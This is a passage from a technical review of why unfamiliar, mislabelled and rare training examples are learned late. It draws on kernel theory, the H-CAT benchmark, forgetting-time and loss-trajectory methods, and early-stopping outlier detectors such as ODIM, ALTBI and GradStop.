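In the last row, the mislabelled example's error grows before it shrinks. Suppose 99 members of the cluster have the label $+1$ and one has the label $-1$. Their average label is .98, and all 100 outputs quickly rise towards it together. By time 5 the mislabelled example has an output of .96 and a target of $-1$, so its error has almost doubled, from 1 to 1.96. The remaining error decays slowly from 1.98, the difference between the average label and the example's own. About 61% of it, or 1.20, is left at time 500. The output doesn't have the same sign as its label until about time 680, long after the isolated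 example has reached its target.

### What this predicts for unfamiliar training examples

According to this model, a network fits isolated unfamiliar examples late, but it does fit them, whereas examples in the hard-to-learn region keep a low probability for the true label throughout training. If we take $(1+y f)/2$ as a rough stand-in for that probability, the isolated example has a probability of .52 at time 5 and .997 at time 500. With two labels, it starts halfway up the data map and climbs. With ten, it would start near the bottom and look hard to learn until the network fit it. The mislabelled example has a probability of .02 at time 5 and .40 at time 500, which is much closer to what Adila and Kang expected of OOD data.

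To fit an isolated example eventually, a model must also be flexible enough to give that example its own output. Linear regression with fewer parameters than examples usually cannot do this. For that case, *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) bounds the distance between the final solution and the one that best fits the majority. The bound tightens as the majority grows relative to the minority, or as the majority's inputs become more varied. A small unfamiliar group could therefore have large errors however long training lasts.

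A large OOD group with consistent labels should be easy to learn. In the worked example, the OOD cluster lags behind the familiar one only because it is half the size, and an OOD cluster of 200 would be learned faster than the familiar one. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, instead of the squared error used here. In its idealised setting without noise, the model learns classes one after another, starting with the most frequent. So rarity slows learning, and OOD examples are learned slowly only if they are also rare. The same reasoning applies when the target is the input itself instead of a label, and a 2026 theorem on autoencoders covers this case.

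The labels have to be consistent, though. If half the OOD cluster were labeled $+1$ and half $-1$, the errors would sum to zero and the whole cluster would have an eigenvalue of 0.1. About 61% of its error would remain at time 500, so these 50 examples would be much slower to fit than a single isolated one.

The last row of the table also gives numbers for the dog labelled "cat". A familiar input with a wrong label takes longer to fit than an isolated unfamiliar input, whatever label the unfamiliar input has. This is the opposite of the ranking that a detector based on low confidence would need, and it is why some methods retrain a model on unseen inputs with arbitrary labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved a related result in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. In their model of the data, the first few iterations fit the correct labels and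 have almost no effect on the fit to the wrong ones, which take many more iterations to fit.

Ren observed the whole detour in a small network trained on artificial data with three classes. The network's predictions for easy examples moved almost straight to their labels. For an example with a misleading label, the prediction first moved towards the class that the example's position suggested, then turned towards the assigned label. Ren calls this a "zig-zag" path. Neighboring examples have more influence on the prediction at first because there are many of them and their errors are as large as the example's own. Once the network has fitted the neighbors, their errors and influence vanish.

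Besides its neighbors and label, an example's similarity to itself, $K(x,x)$, affects how fast it is learned, because the eigenvalue of an isolated example depends on it. The worked example sets $K(x,x)$ to 1. In general it equals the squared length of $\nabla f(x)$, so it is larger for inputs whose output is more sensitive to the parameters. An isolated example with a self-similarity of 4 would be learned four times as fast. Unfamiliar inputs could also have higher or lower self-similarity than familiar ones.

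### When the linear picture holds

All of this assumes that the kernel stays constant during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does in the limit of infinite width. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that very wide networks behave like models that are linear in their parameters, as long as the learning rate is below a threshold. The linear models' predictions also matched the training of some practical networks of finite width. However, the proofs can require enormous widths. In the theorem by Arora and colleagues, the required width grows with at least the seventh power of the number of examples, so doubling the dataset multiplies the width by at least 128.

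Scaling up a model's output can also keep its kernel nearly fixed. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any parametric model can be trained in this "lazy" way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. Its outputs can then change a lot while its parameters, and hence its kernel, barely change. But *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from this regime. Their internal representations adapt, and the kernel changes to suit the task.

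Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how much this matters. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, froze the kernel at different points and continued with linear training. Freezing it at the start gave a high error. Freezing it after three or four epochs cut that error by at least two thirds, and freezing it after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as ordinary training. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs and then kept changing slowly.

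The kernel's early change is a problem for data maps because two examples that are dissimilar at the start of training may be similar a few epochs later. The model can then start learning an unfamiliar example faster, which the fixed-kernel formula would not predict. A pretrained model such as RoBERTa starts the new task with useful representations, so its kernel may change less, but Fort and colleagues did not test this.

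The predictions about order don't require a constant kernel. Ren's analysis assumes only that the ranking of similarities stays roughly stable, so that examples that strongly influence each other early on still do later. In the digit experiment, the ranking was roughly stable after about 30 epochs, even though the overall size of the kernel kept changing considerably.

### Learning order in real networks

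The best direct evidence on learning order comes from Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*. They first analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operations between them. Such a network learns fastest along the principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary most. Early in training, the error along component $j$ shrinks at each step by a factor of about

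$$1-\mu\,d_j\,L$$

where $\mu$ is the learning rate, $d_j$ measures how much the data vary along that component, and $L$ is the number of layers. The labels do not appear in this factor. They determine only which components the network needs.

To compare this with ordinary networks, Hacohen and Weinshall scored each example by how often a group of networks classified it correctly over the course of training, which is the data map's correctness averaged over many runs. The scores from linear and nonlinear networks had a correlation of .85. For images of cats and dogs, they also counted how many principal components a linear classifier needed to get each image right. Images that needed more components had lower scores (a correlation of −.93), meaning they were learned later.

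These correlations could have another cause, so Hacohen and Weinshall also removed the supposed cause by "whitening" the images, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. In linear networks, this made the order of learning much less reproducible between groups of networks. In VGG-19, a standard image network, whitening had a much smaller effect overall, but the correlation between groups fell by half among the fastest-learned fifth of the examples. Principal components therefore explain only part of the order in nonlinear networks, mostly among the examples learned first.

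Two-layer linear networks fitted real labels faster than shuffled ones on natural images, but fitted both equally fast on whitened images. Wrong labels are evidently slow to learn when fitting them requires directions in which the data hardly vary, rather than because they are wrong.

The same should be true of unfamiliar inputs, which a network could learn early or late depending on how they differ from the training data. If an OOD image differs along a direction with a lot of variation, perhaps something as simple as overall brightness, the network could learn it early. If it differs in fine details, learning would probably take longer.

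### Inputs that the model never trains on

Adila and Kang kept their OOD examples out of training, so the predictions about fitting do not apply to them. A held-out input has no error of its own to correct. Its output moves only because of training steps on other examples. With a constant kernel and squared error, the solution given by Lee and colleagues can be written as

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \frac{k(x)\cdot v_i}{\lambda_i}\,\bigl(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\bigr)\,c_i(0)$$

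where $f_0(x)$ is the output before training and $k(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and each training example. The true label of $x$ appears nowhere in the formula. If $x$ has no similarity to any training example, every term in the sum is zero and the output stays where it started.

Suppose the training set is the familiar cluster of 100, all with the label $+1$, and a held-out input has the same similarity $s$ to each member. The model's output on that input starts at zero and approaches $100s/90.1$, or about $1.11s$, getting 99% of the way there by time 5. The output ends at 1.00 if $s = 0.9$ and at 0.33 if $s = 0.3$, and it stays at 0 if $s = 0$.

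If the input with a similarity of 0.9 has the true label $+1$, it will be among the easy examples. If its true label is $-1$, the model is confidently wrong about it. Longer training eventually corrects the error on a mislabelled training example, but it won't correct this one unless the kernel changes or other training examples move the output toward $-1$.

**A held-out input can therefore look hard to learn for two reasons.** It may resemble the training data too little for training to change its output much, or it may resemble training examples with a different label. The first produces something like the flat example from the data map, and the second produces something like the sinking one. Both can land in the hard-to-learn region, but only the flat one is hard because it is unfamiliar.

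Katie Kang (not the Dongyeop Kang of the 2021 hypothesis), Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a tendency towards the first outcome in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested trained networks on eight datasets, mostly images but also Amazon reviews, with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. The more easily a small separate model could tell the shifted data from the training data, the closer the network's average prediction came to a constant. For classifiers, this constant was roughly the frequency of each label in the training set, which is the best prediction possible without using the input.

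Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depends mostly on the biases, the parameters that act the same way on every input. This also fits the kernel account. In Jacot and colleagues' formula for the kernel, biases add a constant to the similarity between any two inputs, so the prediction for even a completely unfamiliar input should move somewhat towards the average label.

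This tendency does not always put unfamiliar inputs in the hard-to-learn region. If 90% of the training examples share one label, an unfamiliar input with that label has a confidence of about .90 and looks easy. The trend Kang and colleagues found also describes whole datasets, so individual inputs may still get confident wrong predictions. They report exceptions too, such as adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network.

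The random noise that fooled Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier also shows that similarity in the kernel need not match what a person sees. In a network without biases, like the kind Arora and colleagues studied, doubling every pixel value of an image doubles both its similarity to every training example and the network's output. An image with extreme pixel values can therefore get a confident prediction without looking like anything in the training set.

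The formula for held-out inputs also allows an output to reverse direction during training, because the terms with large eigenvalues act first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects shortcuts, such as the word-overlap heuristic, with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. A model would then learn the shortcut early and the exceptions later. Its output on a held-out pair that contradicts the heuristic would move first towards the wrong label, then towards the right one as the terms with smaller eigenvalues took effect. RoBERTa-base's steep improvement on such HANS pairs after its first epoch is consistent with this account, although a changing kernel could produce the same result.

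## Experiments with unfamiliar labelled examples placed in the training set

The most direct way to test whether an unfamiliar example is hard to learn is to label it and put it in the training set. The kernel model predicts that the network will learn the example late if it is isolated or if similar examples have conflicting labels, and early if it belongs to a large group with consistent labels.

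In most of these experiments, researchers add a known set of unusual examples to a clean dataset, train a network on the combined data, and check whether a score computed during training picks out the added examples.

### The H-CAT benchmark

The largest experiment is in *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024). Their benchmark, H-CAT, compares 13 methods of scoring how hard an example is, on 8 kinds of hard example. It covers more than 14,000 setups, each a combination of method, kind of example, share of planted examples, dataset, network and random seed. Seedat and colleagues say nobody had previously measured how well Data Maps, the method of Swayamdipta and colleagues, finds OOD examples.

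The main tests use MNIST and CIFAR-10, because fewer than 0.5% of the labels in those datasets are wrong. ImageNet has more than 5% wrong labels, which would get mixed up with the planted examples. The networks were LeNet, a small network with 7 layers, and ResNet-18, which has 18. Seedat and colleagues trained them for 10 or 20 epochs and planted these examples:

| Kind of example | What changes | Label | Share of the training set |
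|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, uniform | Only the label | Any wrong label, with equal probability | 10–50% |
| Mislabelled, asymmetric | Only the label | A wrong label, with some mix-ups more likely than others | 10–50% |
| Mislabelled, instance-specific | Only the label | A label that people might confuse with the right one, such as "7" for a 1 | 10–50% |
| Near OOD, covariate shift | Random noise over the image | Original | 10–50% |
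| Near OOD, domain shift | Texture, through edge detection and smoothing | Original | 10–50% |
| Far OOD | A CIFAR-10 image replaces an MNIST digit, or the reverse | That of the replaced image | 5–25% |
| Atypical, shifted | Part of the image is cut off | Original | 5–25% |
| Atypical, zoomed | The image is magnified | Original | 5–25% |

Atypical examples are rare but possible under the training distribution, whereas OOD examples fall outside it. In a dataset of adult patients, a young man with prostate cancer would be atypical and a child would be far OOD. Image researchers would usually count the near-OOD images as in-distribution.

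Most of the 13 methods use training dynamics. Data Maps and a similar method, Data-IQ, score hardness by confidence. AUM (area under the margin) takes the network's raw output for the example's label, subtracts the highest raw output for any other label, and averages the difference over the epochs. Other methods use the loss, the gradients, or how often the network goes from classifying an example correctly to misclassifying it. Variance of Gradients, one of the gradient methods, can also score unseen inputs. Prototypicality instead measures how far an example is from the average of its class in the network's internal representation.

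The H-CAT benchmark uses variability only to identify ambiguous examples, so it tests whether OOD examples have lower confidence than ordinary ones. This is weaker than Adila and Kang's claim that OOD examples stay in the hard-to-learn region. An OOD example that the network learns halfway through training ends up in the ambiguous region, but it still ranks as harder than most ordinary examples, so H-CAT would count it as a successful detection.

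### Which planted examples were easy to find

Seedat and colleagues measured detection by AUROC and by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged examples that were planted, and recall is the share of planted examples that get flagged. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of planted examples in the data, or about 0.05 when they make up 5% and 0.5 when they make up half.

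Far-OOD examples and uniformly mislabelled ones were among the easiest to find. Atypical examples and instance-specific label errors were much harder to find. Comparing far-OOD with atypical examples is reasonably fair because they made up the same shares of the data, and the same is true of the two kinds of label error. Comparing far-OOD with near-OOD examples is less straightforward because the near-OOD examples sometimes made up half the training set.

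Data Maps, Data-IQ and AUM, which follow the network's outputs for the label over training, performed best overall. Methods of the same type did not differ significantly, so the result favors confidence-based scores in general rather than Data Maps in particular. If the problem is known to be a shift in the inputs, Seedat and colleagues suggest distance-based methods such as Prototypicality, which don't depend on how quickly the network learns.

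All the methods got worse as the share of hard examples rose. The drop in AUPRC understates the problem, because a random ranking's AUPRC rises with that share. Seedat and colleagues recommend using the methods only when the share is low. They attribute the decline to hard and ordinary examples becoming less distinct as the share approaches one half. Under the kernel model, another possible reason for near-OOD images is that they have correct labels, so a larger group of them is easier to learn. Once half the training images are noisy, a noisy image is no longer unfamiliar.

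The pattern held on two tabular datasets and on chest X-rays whose labels several radiologists had checked. The confidence-based methods also ranked examples fairly consistently across random seeds, with LeNet and ResNet-18, and at both 10 and 20 epochs.

Seedat and colleagues also made the changes more severe, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 2, the shift from 5 to 20 pixels and the magnification from 2 to 10 times. Every method scored the more severe version as harder, which fits the idea that less familiar inputs are harder to learn. But severe changes also destroy information. An MNIST image is only 28 pixels wide, so a shift of 20 pixels can remove most of the digit, and what is left would be hard to learn even if such images were familiar.

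The scores based on probabilities changed less than those based on loss or gradients, perhaps partly because the same change in probability can produce a larger relative change in loss. If the probability of the label falls from .90 to .80, confidence drops by 11% while the loss, $-\ln p$, more than doubles.

### What the labels contribute

The far-OOD result fits the hypothesis, but it is hard to interpret because each far-OOD example is both unfamiliar and arbitrarily labelled. When a CIFAR-10 frog replaces a handwritten 7, it keeps the label "7". Seedat and colleagues define OOD examples as ones for which the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, but no digit is the right label for a frog.

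These examples also have many others like them in the training set. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a 5% share is 3,000 photographs and a 25% share is 15,000. A network can easily learn to tell photographs from digits, but this doesn't help it predict the photographs' labels, because similar photographs have different labels. Until it memorises them individually, its best prediction for any photograph is a probability of about .10 for each digit. This is the flat example from the data map, and with ten labels it is close to the bottom of the map. Conflicting labels would therefore make the photographs hard to learn even if most of the training set were photographs.

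The near-OOD examples are a better test of unfamiliarity because their labels are still right. A similar test for far OOD would mix two unrelated datasets and keep each one's original labels. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) did this with MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, although they were not studying OOD detection. The network learned the CIFAR-10 images more slowly than the digits, and it learned many correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images no faster than mislabelled images.

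Neither dataset is the unfamiliar one in an even mixture, so this is not a sign of unfamiliarity. Maini and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 images as complex, meaning that learning them takes a more complicated rule or more examples. If the main dataset were CIFAR-10 and the OOD examples were correctly labelled digits, the digits might well be easier to learn, which would reverse the ranking that a detector needs.

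### Mislabelled, rare or out of distribution?

In their main tests, Seedat and colleagues planted one kind of hard example at a time, so a low-confidence example was either the planted kind or a difficult ordinary example. A real dataset can contain label errors, rare cases and OOD inputs together, and a low position on the map does not show which kind an example is. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that the methods "cannot tell you which hardness type exists in a dataset". In a supplementary test they combined near-OOD changes with label errors, and the methods that did well on each problem separately also did well on the combination. This shows only that the methods can find examples with both problems, not that they can distinguish between them.

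The confusion matters because the right response depends on the cause. A mislabelled example needs a new label, an OOD example may need to be removed, and a rare but valid example should usually stay, though the dataset might need more like it.

Maini and colleagues tested how rarity affects learning time. CIFAR-100's classes form 20 groups of 5, and they trained a network to predict the group using 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images from the five classes in each. To separate rarity from difficulty, they repeated the experiment with 20 random choices of which classes were common. The time the network took to learn an example was strongly correlated with the size of its class, as the kernel model predicts. An ordinary example from a small class can therefore take as long to learn as an unfamiliar one.

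Their solution is to measure forgetting as well as learning. They split the data into two random halves and trained a network on the first until it predicted the given label for every example, including the mislabelled ones. Then they continued training on the second half only and recorded each first-half example's forgetting time, the epoch after which the network never predicts its given label again.

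The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones not at all. When 10% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong, forgetting time identified the mislabelled examples with an AUROC of 0.94. Scores from the first round of training, including a measure of average confidence, had AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.90. In the mixture of MNIST and CIFAR-10, forgetting time also separated the mislabelled images from the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images that the network had learned just as slowly.

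A likely reason is that the speed of forgetting depends on how many similar examples are in the second half of the data. A mislabelled dog has many correctly labelled dogs there, and training on them pulls the model's output for it back towards "dog". A rare example has few similar examples there, so the model's output for it changes slowly. An isolated OOD example also has few, so forgetting time should help to tell it from mislabelled examples, but not from rare ones.

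Using early forgetting to find label errors can also flag correctly labelled images. In a task with only horses and airplanes, the images that the network forgot first included horses against the sky and airplanes on green backgrounds. These images didn't fit the shortcut of classifying by background. A familiar object in an unfamiliar setting could be mistaken for a label error for the same reason.

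### Comparing whole trajectories

A data map does not record the order of an example's probabilities across epochs. Suppose the probability of the true label is .1, .1, .9 and .9 over four epochs for one example, and .9, .9, .1 and .1 for another. The network learns the first example and forgets the second, but both have a confidence of .50 and a variability of .40, so they fall on the same point on the map.

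In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) record an example's loss after each epoch and compare the full loss curve with those of examples whose type they already know. The loss curves of the two examples above differ by about 2.2 at every epoch, so the distance between them is 4.4.

The known examples come from reference sets of 250 examples each, which Siddiqui and colleagues planted in the training data. They used six types:

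- typical images, which a network usually gets right even without training on them
- atypical images, which it usually gets wrong in that case
- images with random labels
- images of pure noise with random labels
- ordinary images with added noise
- OOD images

To classify a new example, the method finds the 20 reference examples with the closest loss curves. If 14 of these have random labels and 6 are atypical, it assigns the new example a probability of 0.7 of being mislabelled and 0.3 of being atypical.

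Siddiqui and colleagues also tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, using another 250 examples of each type. With the four types that were easiest to separate, the method identified the correct type 81.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With all six, accuracy fell to about 78%. The network learned typical examples fastest and examples with random labels, which they call "Random Output", slowest. The types that overlapped were OOD and Random Output.

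This is the confusion the objection predicts, but it is only partial. An overall accuracy of 78% implies about 70% on the two overlapping types if accuracy on the other four stayed at 81.9%, and more if it fell.

The overlap also suggests that the OOD examples were slow to learn, as Adila and Kang would expect. But Siddiqui and colleagues do not explain how they made the OOD set, though they do for the other five. If its images had labels that did not fit them, like a frog labelled "7", that mismatch would make the set resemble the randomly labelled images.

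With a labelled reference set, there is no need to assume that unfamiliar examples are hard to learn. Their trajectories only have to resemble those of the unfamiliar examples in the reference set, whether the network learns them late, early or in some unusual pattern. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this approach on Waterbirds and CelebA, where a misleading feature such as the background causes errors on a minority of the images. Matching trajectories identified these minority images at least as well as flagging whatever the network still got wrong after a set number of epochs.

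The method requires someone to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar example to expect. Noisy photographs in the reference set, for example, may not help find drawings. The reference examples usually have to be part of the training run too, because Siddiqui and colleagues found that the trajectories could drift when these examples were left out. They also acknowledge that the method fails when two types of example have the same trajectory.

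### Images from web searches

Web-collected datasets contain unfamiliar examples that nobody added on purpose. Researchers build these datasets by searching the web for each class name and using the search term as the label. Some of the images returned show a different class from the dataset, which is an ordinary label error. Others show something outside the list of classes, so no label in the dataset would be right for them. Researchers call this open-set label noise.

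Open-set noise is the more common problem in web-labelled datasets. *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data* (2021) studies the kinds of label noise to expect in them. *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise* (Albert, Valmadre and colleagues, 2024) describes OOD images as by far the dominant kind, with only small amounts of ordinary label error. A low-confidence filter that caught both kinds equally well would therefore find mostly OOD images, although the kernel model suggests that label errors on familiar images are easier to catch. The contents of the hard-to-learn region depend largely on the dataset, and in SNLI most of the examples that a confidence-based filter flagged were instead mislabelled or ambiguous.

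Other methods try to separate the two kinds of noise without relying on the given labels. Albert et al. (2022), in *Embedding Contrastive Unsupervised Features to Cluster In- and Out-of-Distribution Noise*, train a network on the images alone using contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image and different representations to different images. They then cluster the representations within each class. Clean images and OOD images form separate clusters, and mislabelled images appear as outliers.

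A linear boundary in those representations can separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but the separation is weaker on real web data. Albert and colleagues (2024) compared CIFAR-100, with ImageNet images planted in it, to CNWL, a web dataset in which the bad images are known. The web images were harder to separate, probably because search engines return images somewhat related to the search term. An OOD image from a search for "jaguar", for example, is more likely to show a car than a random object. Results with planted images, including those from H-CAT, may therefore overstate how well the separation works on real data. Using representations from earlier layers restored much of the separation.

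The 2024 study also shows that being hard to learn differs substantially from being unfamiliar. Albert and colleagues compared their linear boundary with two existing noise detectors, PLS, which uses the loss, and RRL, which uses distances between images and their labels. PLS and RRL scores correlated above .8 with each other, but the linear boundary correlated below .5 with either. The boundary was also better at finding bad images. If high loss and unfamiliarity were nearly the same property, the boundary should have agreed much more closely with PLS.

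They then removed the images that each method flagged and trained a new classifier on the rest. The figures are percentages of correct answers on CNWL:

| Images removed before training | 20% bad images | 80% bad images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 38.5 |
| Those flagged by PLS | 59.5 | 45.1 |
| Those flagged by the linear boundary, estimated from PLS's flags | 58.6 | 41.3 |
| All the bad images and no others | 60.2 | 46.2 |

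The linear boundary found more of the bad images than PLS did, but removing the images it flagged gave a worse classifier. Albert and colleagues traced this to the clean images it wrongly flagged, most of which showed the object on a plain black or white background. Contrastive learning had grouped these images by background, regardless of the object. PLS correctly kept most of them, because an object with nothing around it is easy to learn.

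## Experiments with unlabelled outliers in the training set

A photograph with the label "7" could be hard to learn because of its content or its label. Unsupervised outlier detection avoids this confusion by using no labels. The dataset contains mostly normal examples, called inliers, and a minority of outliers. The task is to rank the outliers first without knowing which examples they are.

The model is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input into a list of internal values, usually shorter than the input, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from that list. If $F(x)$ is the rebuilt version of $x$, the reconstruction error is $\lVert x-F(x)\rVert^2$. An example is hard to learn if this error stays large.

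In *ODIM*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2023) proposed using each example's loss early in training as its outlier score. The method relies on the tendency of a model trained on data containing outliers to fit the inliers first, which they call the inlier-memorization effect.

### Why inliers should come first

The argument for this order predates the name "inlier priority", which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2019) used in *Effective End-to-End Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network*. Their method, E3Outlier, transforms each image, for example by rotating it, and trains a network to recognise the transformation, which serves as the label. The outlier score is based on entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the possible answers. They reported gains of up to 30% in AUROC over earlier methods.

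Part of the argument concerns numbers. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) writes the total loss as a weighted average of the mean loss on inliers and the mean loss on outliers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{n_{\mathrm{in}}}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{in}} + \frac{n_{\mathrm{out}}}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}$$

If 5% of the training examples are outliers, reducing the mean inlier loss by 0.1 lowers the mean loss over the whole training set by 0.095. The same reduction in the mean outlier loss lowers it by only 0.005, so gradient descent can reduce the overall loss much more by fitting the inliers.

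The direction of the gradients also matters. Suppose 95 inliers and 5 outliers each contribute a gradient of length 1. If the inliers are alike, their gradients point the same way and add up to a length of 95, whereas if the outliers have nothing in common, their gradients are roughly perpendicular and add up to a length of about $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2. This is the kernel account of learning order, in which a model learns large clusters before isolated examples. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, found the idea intuitive but the mathematics needlessly complicated.

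Being more numerous is not quite enough, though, because each outlier often has a larger gradient than each inlier. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GradStop*, derived a condition under which the mean inlier loss is certain to fall faster than the mean outlier loss, provided the learning rate is small enough for both to fall. Let $R$ be the number of inliers per outlier, $r$ the length of the summed inlier gradient divided by that of the summed outlier gradient, and $\theta$ the angle between the two sums. The condition is

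$$r > R\cos\theta + \sqrt{R^2\cos^2\theta + 2R + 1}$$

With 19 inliers per outlier and perpendicular sums, the guarantee requires $r$ to be above 6.2. If all the gradients have the same length and each group is perfectly aligned, $r$ is 19, which is easily enough. If the outliers' gradients are four times as long, $r$ falls to 4.75 and the guarantee no longer applies.

The condition is also stricter when the two groups push the model in similar directions, because training on the inliers then teaches the model much of what it needs for the outliers. At an angle of 60 degrees, $r$ would have to be above 20.9. Outliers that share many features with the inliers may therefore not be learned late.

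### ODIM and the problem of when to stop

Kim and colleagues illustrated the effect with Cardio, a medical dataset of 1,831 examples, about 10% of them outliers. They trained a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that also estimates how probable each input is, and compared the losses of inliers and outliers after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 500 updates. The losses separated over the first 40 updates, but by 500 they overlapped so much that the loss was almost useless for telling the groups apart.

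A detector based on this effect has to stop at the right time without labels to check its performance. ODIM works as follows:

1. Rescale every feature so that it runs from 0 to 1.
2. Train an importance-weighted autoencoder, a refinement of the variational kind, on random batches of 128 examples.
3. After every 10 updates, fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses in the current batch and measure the distance between the curves.
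4. Keep the model with the largest distance so far, and stop after 10 checks in a row without an improvement.
5. Do this with 10 different random initialisations, and use each example's average loss as its outlier score.

The distance in the third step is the Wasserstein distance. For bell curves with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, its most common version is $\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$. Curves centred on .2 and .5, with standard deviations of .05 and .15, are .32 apart. On Cardio, this distance was largest around when the losses separated the outliers best. But both groups of losses could come from inliers, one from a large cluster that the model has already learned and the other from a small cluster that it hasn't.

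The rescaling in the first step matters because the order of learning depends partly on the units of the data. For a simple linear model, Kim and colleagues proved that the average squared length of an example's gradient at the start of training grows with the fourth power of the input's size (the sum of its absolute values). Doubling the input therefore makes the gradient about four times as long. Standardisation, a common alternative that gives every feature a mean of zero, tends to leave inliers with small values and outliers with large ones, which gives the outliers more influence. On 30 tabular datasets, ODIM's average AUROC was 0.790 with rescaling and 0.760 with standardisation.

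Across 46 tabular datasets, ODIM had an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.740 for a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the data. The lead was larger on six image datasets, where ODIM scored 0.813 and the best competitor that Kim and colleagues list in the main text scored 0.757. ODIM is also fast because it stops training so early. On a dataset called Cover, it took 8 seconds, while DeepSVDD, another neural method, took 58 minutes.

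An ordinary data map would often start too late to show this effect, as the MNLI maps may have. Cover has 286,048 examples, so one epoch with batches of 128 takes about 2,235 updates, but the losses may separate most clearly within the first hundred or so.

### ALTBI: removing suspected outliers during training

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *ALTBI*, found that ODIM's stopping rule often chose the wrong update, sometimes one at which the effect was absent. They also noticed that the effect was clearer with fewer outliers in the data. When they varied the share of outliers in the PageBlocks dataset from 1% to 9%, the loss separated outliers from inliers better at the lower shares.

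ALTBI therefore tries to remove outliers as it trains. After 10 ordinary updates, it makes 80 more, each ignoring the 8% of the batch with the highest loss. The batch also grows by 3% per update, from 128 examples to about 1,320, which makes the later updates less noisy. ALTBI has no stopping rule. It scores each example by its average loss over updates 61 to 80.

Cho and colleagues proved that, if the effect is present and persists, an upper bound on the share of outliers among the examples ALTBI keeps shrinks by 3% per update. Calculating the loss threshold used in the proof requires knowing which examples are inliers, so the practical version drops a fixed 8% of examples instead. Dropping a fixed share works less well when the data contain many outliers. About 40% of the examples in SpamBase, a dataset of emails, are outliers, so even if ALTBI dropped only outliers, they would still make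 up about 35% of the rest.

ALTBI is better suited to detecting outliers than to measuring the order in which a model naturally learns examples. Once ALTBI starts excluding an example, the model stops training on it, so its loss can stay high for that reason alone. In large datasets, the model may also never train on many of the examples. ALTBI's batches contain about 42,000 examples in total, less than 15% of Cover, so on the full dataset the model would score most examples without having trained on them.

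### GradStop: when training makes detection worse

Zhang and colleagues show why the timing matters. They trained an autoencoder on the Shuttle dataset, where about 7% of the examples are outliers. The loss kept falling, but the AUROC fluctuated and then declined as the model learned to reconstruct the outliers. When they removed the outliers from the training data, the AUROC did not decline.

Other combinations of model and data behaved differently. On Vowels, a small speech dataset, the autoencoder's AUROC kept rising throughout training. DeepSVDD, which tries to map all the data into a small sphere, had an AUROC that fell from the start on the same dataset, so no fixed number of epochs could suit both models.

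GradStop looks for the best stopping point in the gradients. It takes up to 400 examples and selects the 20 with the longest gradients, which are more likely to be outliers, and the 20 with the shortest, which are more likely to be inliers. It then measures how well the gradients $g_1,\dots,g_k$ in each group agree:

$$C = \frac{\lVert \sum_i g_i\rVert}{\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert}$$

$C$ is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. For three perpendicular gradients of equal length, it is $\sqrt{3}/3$, or about 0.58. Training continues while $C$ is clearly higher for the likely inliers than for the likely outliers, and it stops when this advantage is small and has not grown for a set number of epochs. GradStop also checks the angle between the two groups' summed gradients early in training. If the angle averages more than 90 degrees, GradStop goes back to the untrained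 network and uses that network's errors as the scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested GradStop with four models on 47 tabular datasets. The last column gives the number of datasets on which it improved detection:

| Model | AUROC with full training | AUROC with GradStop | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSVDD | 0.502 | 0.648 | 38 |
| Autoencoder | 0.758 | 0.775 | 24 |
| RDP | 0.742 | 0.747 | 22 |
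| Variational autoencoder | 0.746 | 0.747 | 17 |

RDP and the variational autoencoder both restrict the internal values the encoder can use. Zhang and colleagues think this keeps the models from fitting the outliers closely, so early stopping would help little.

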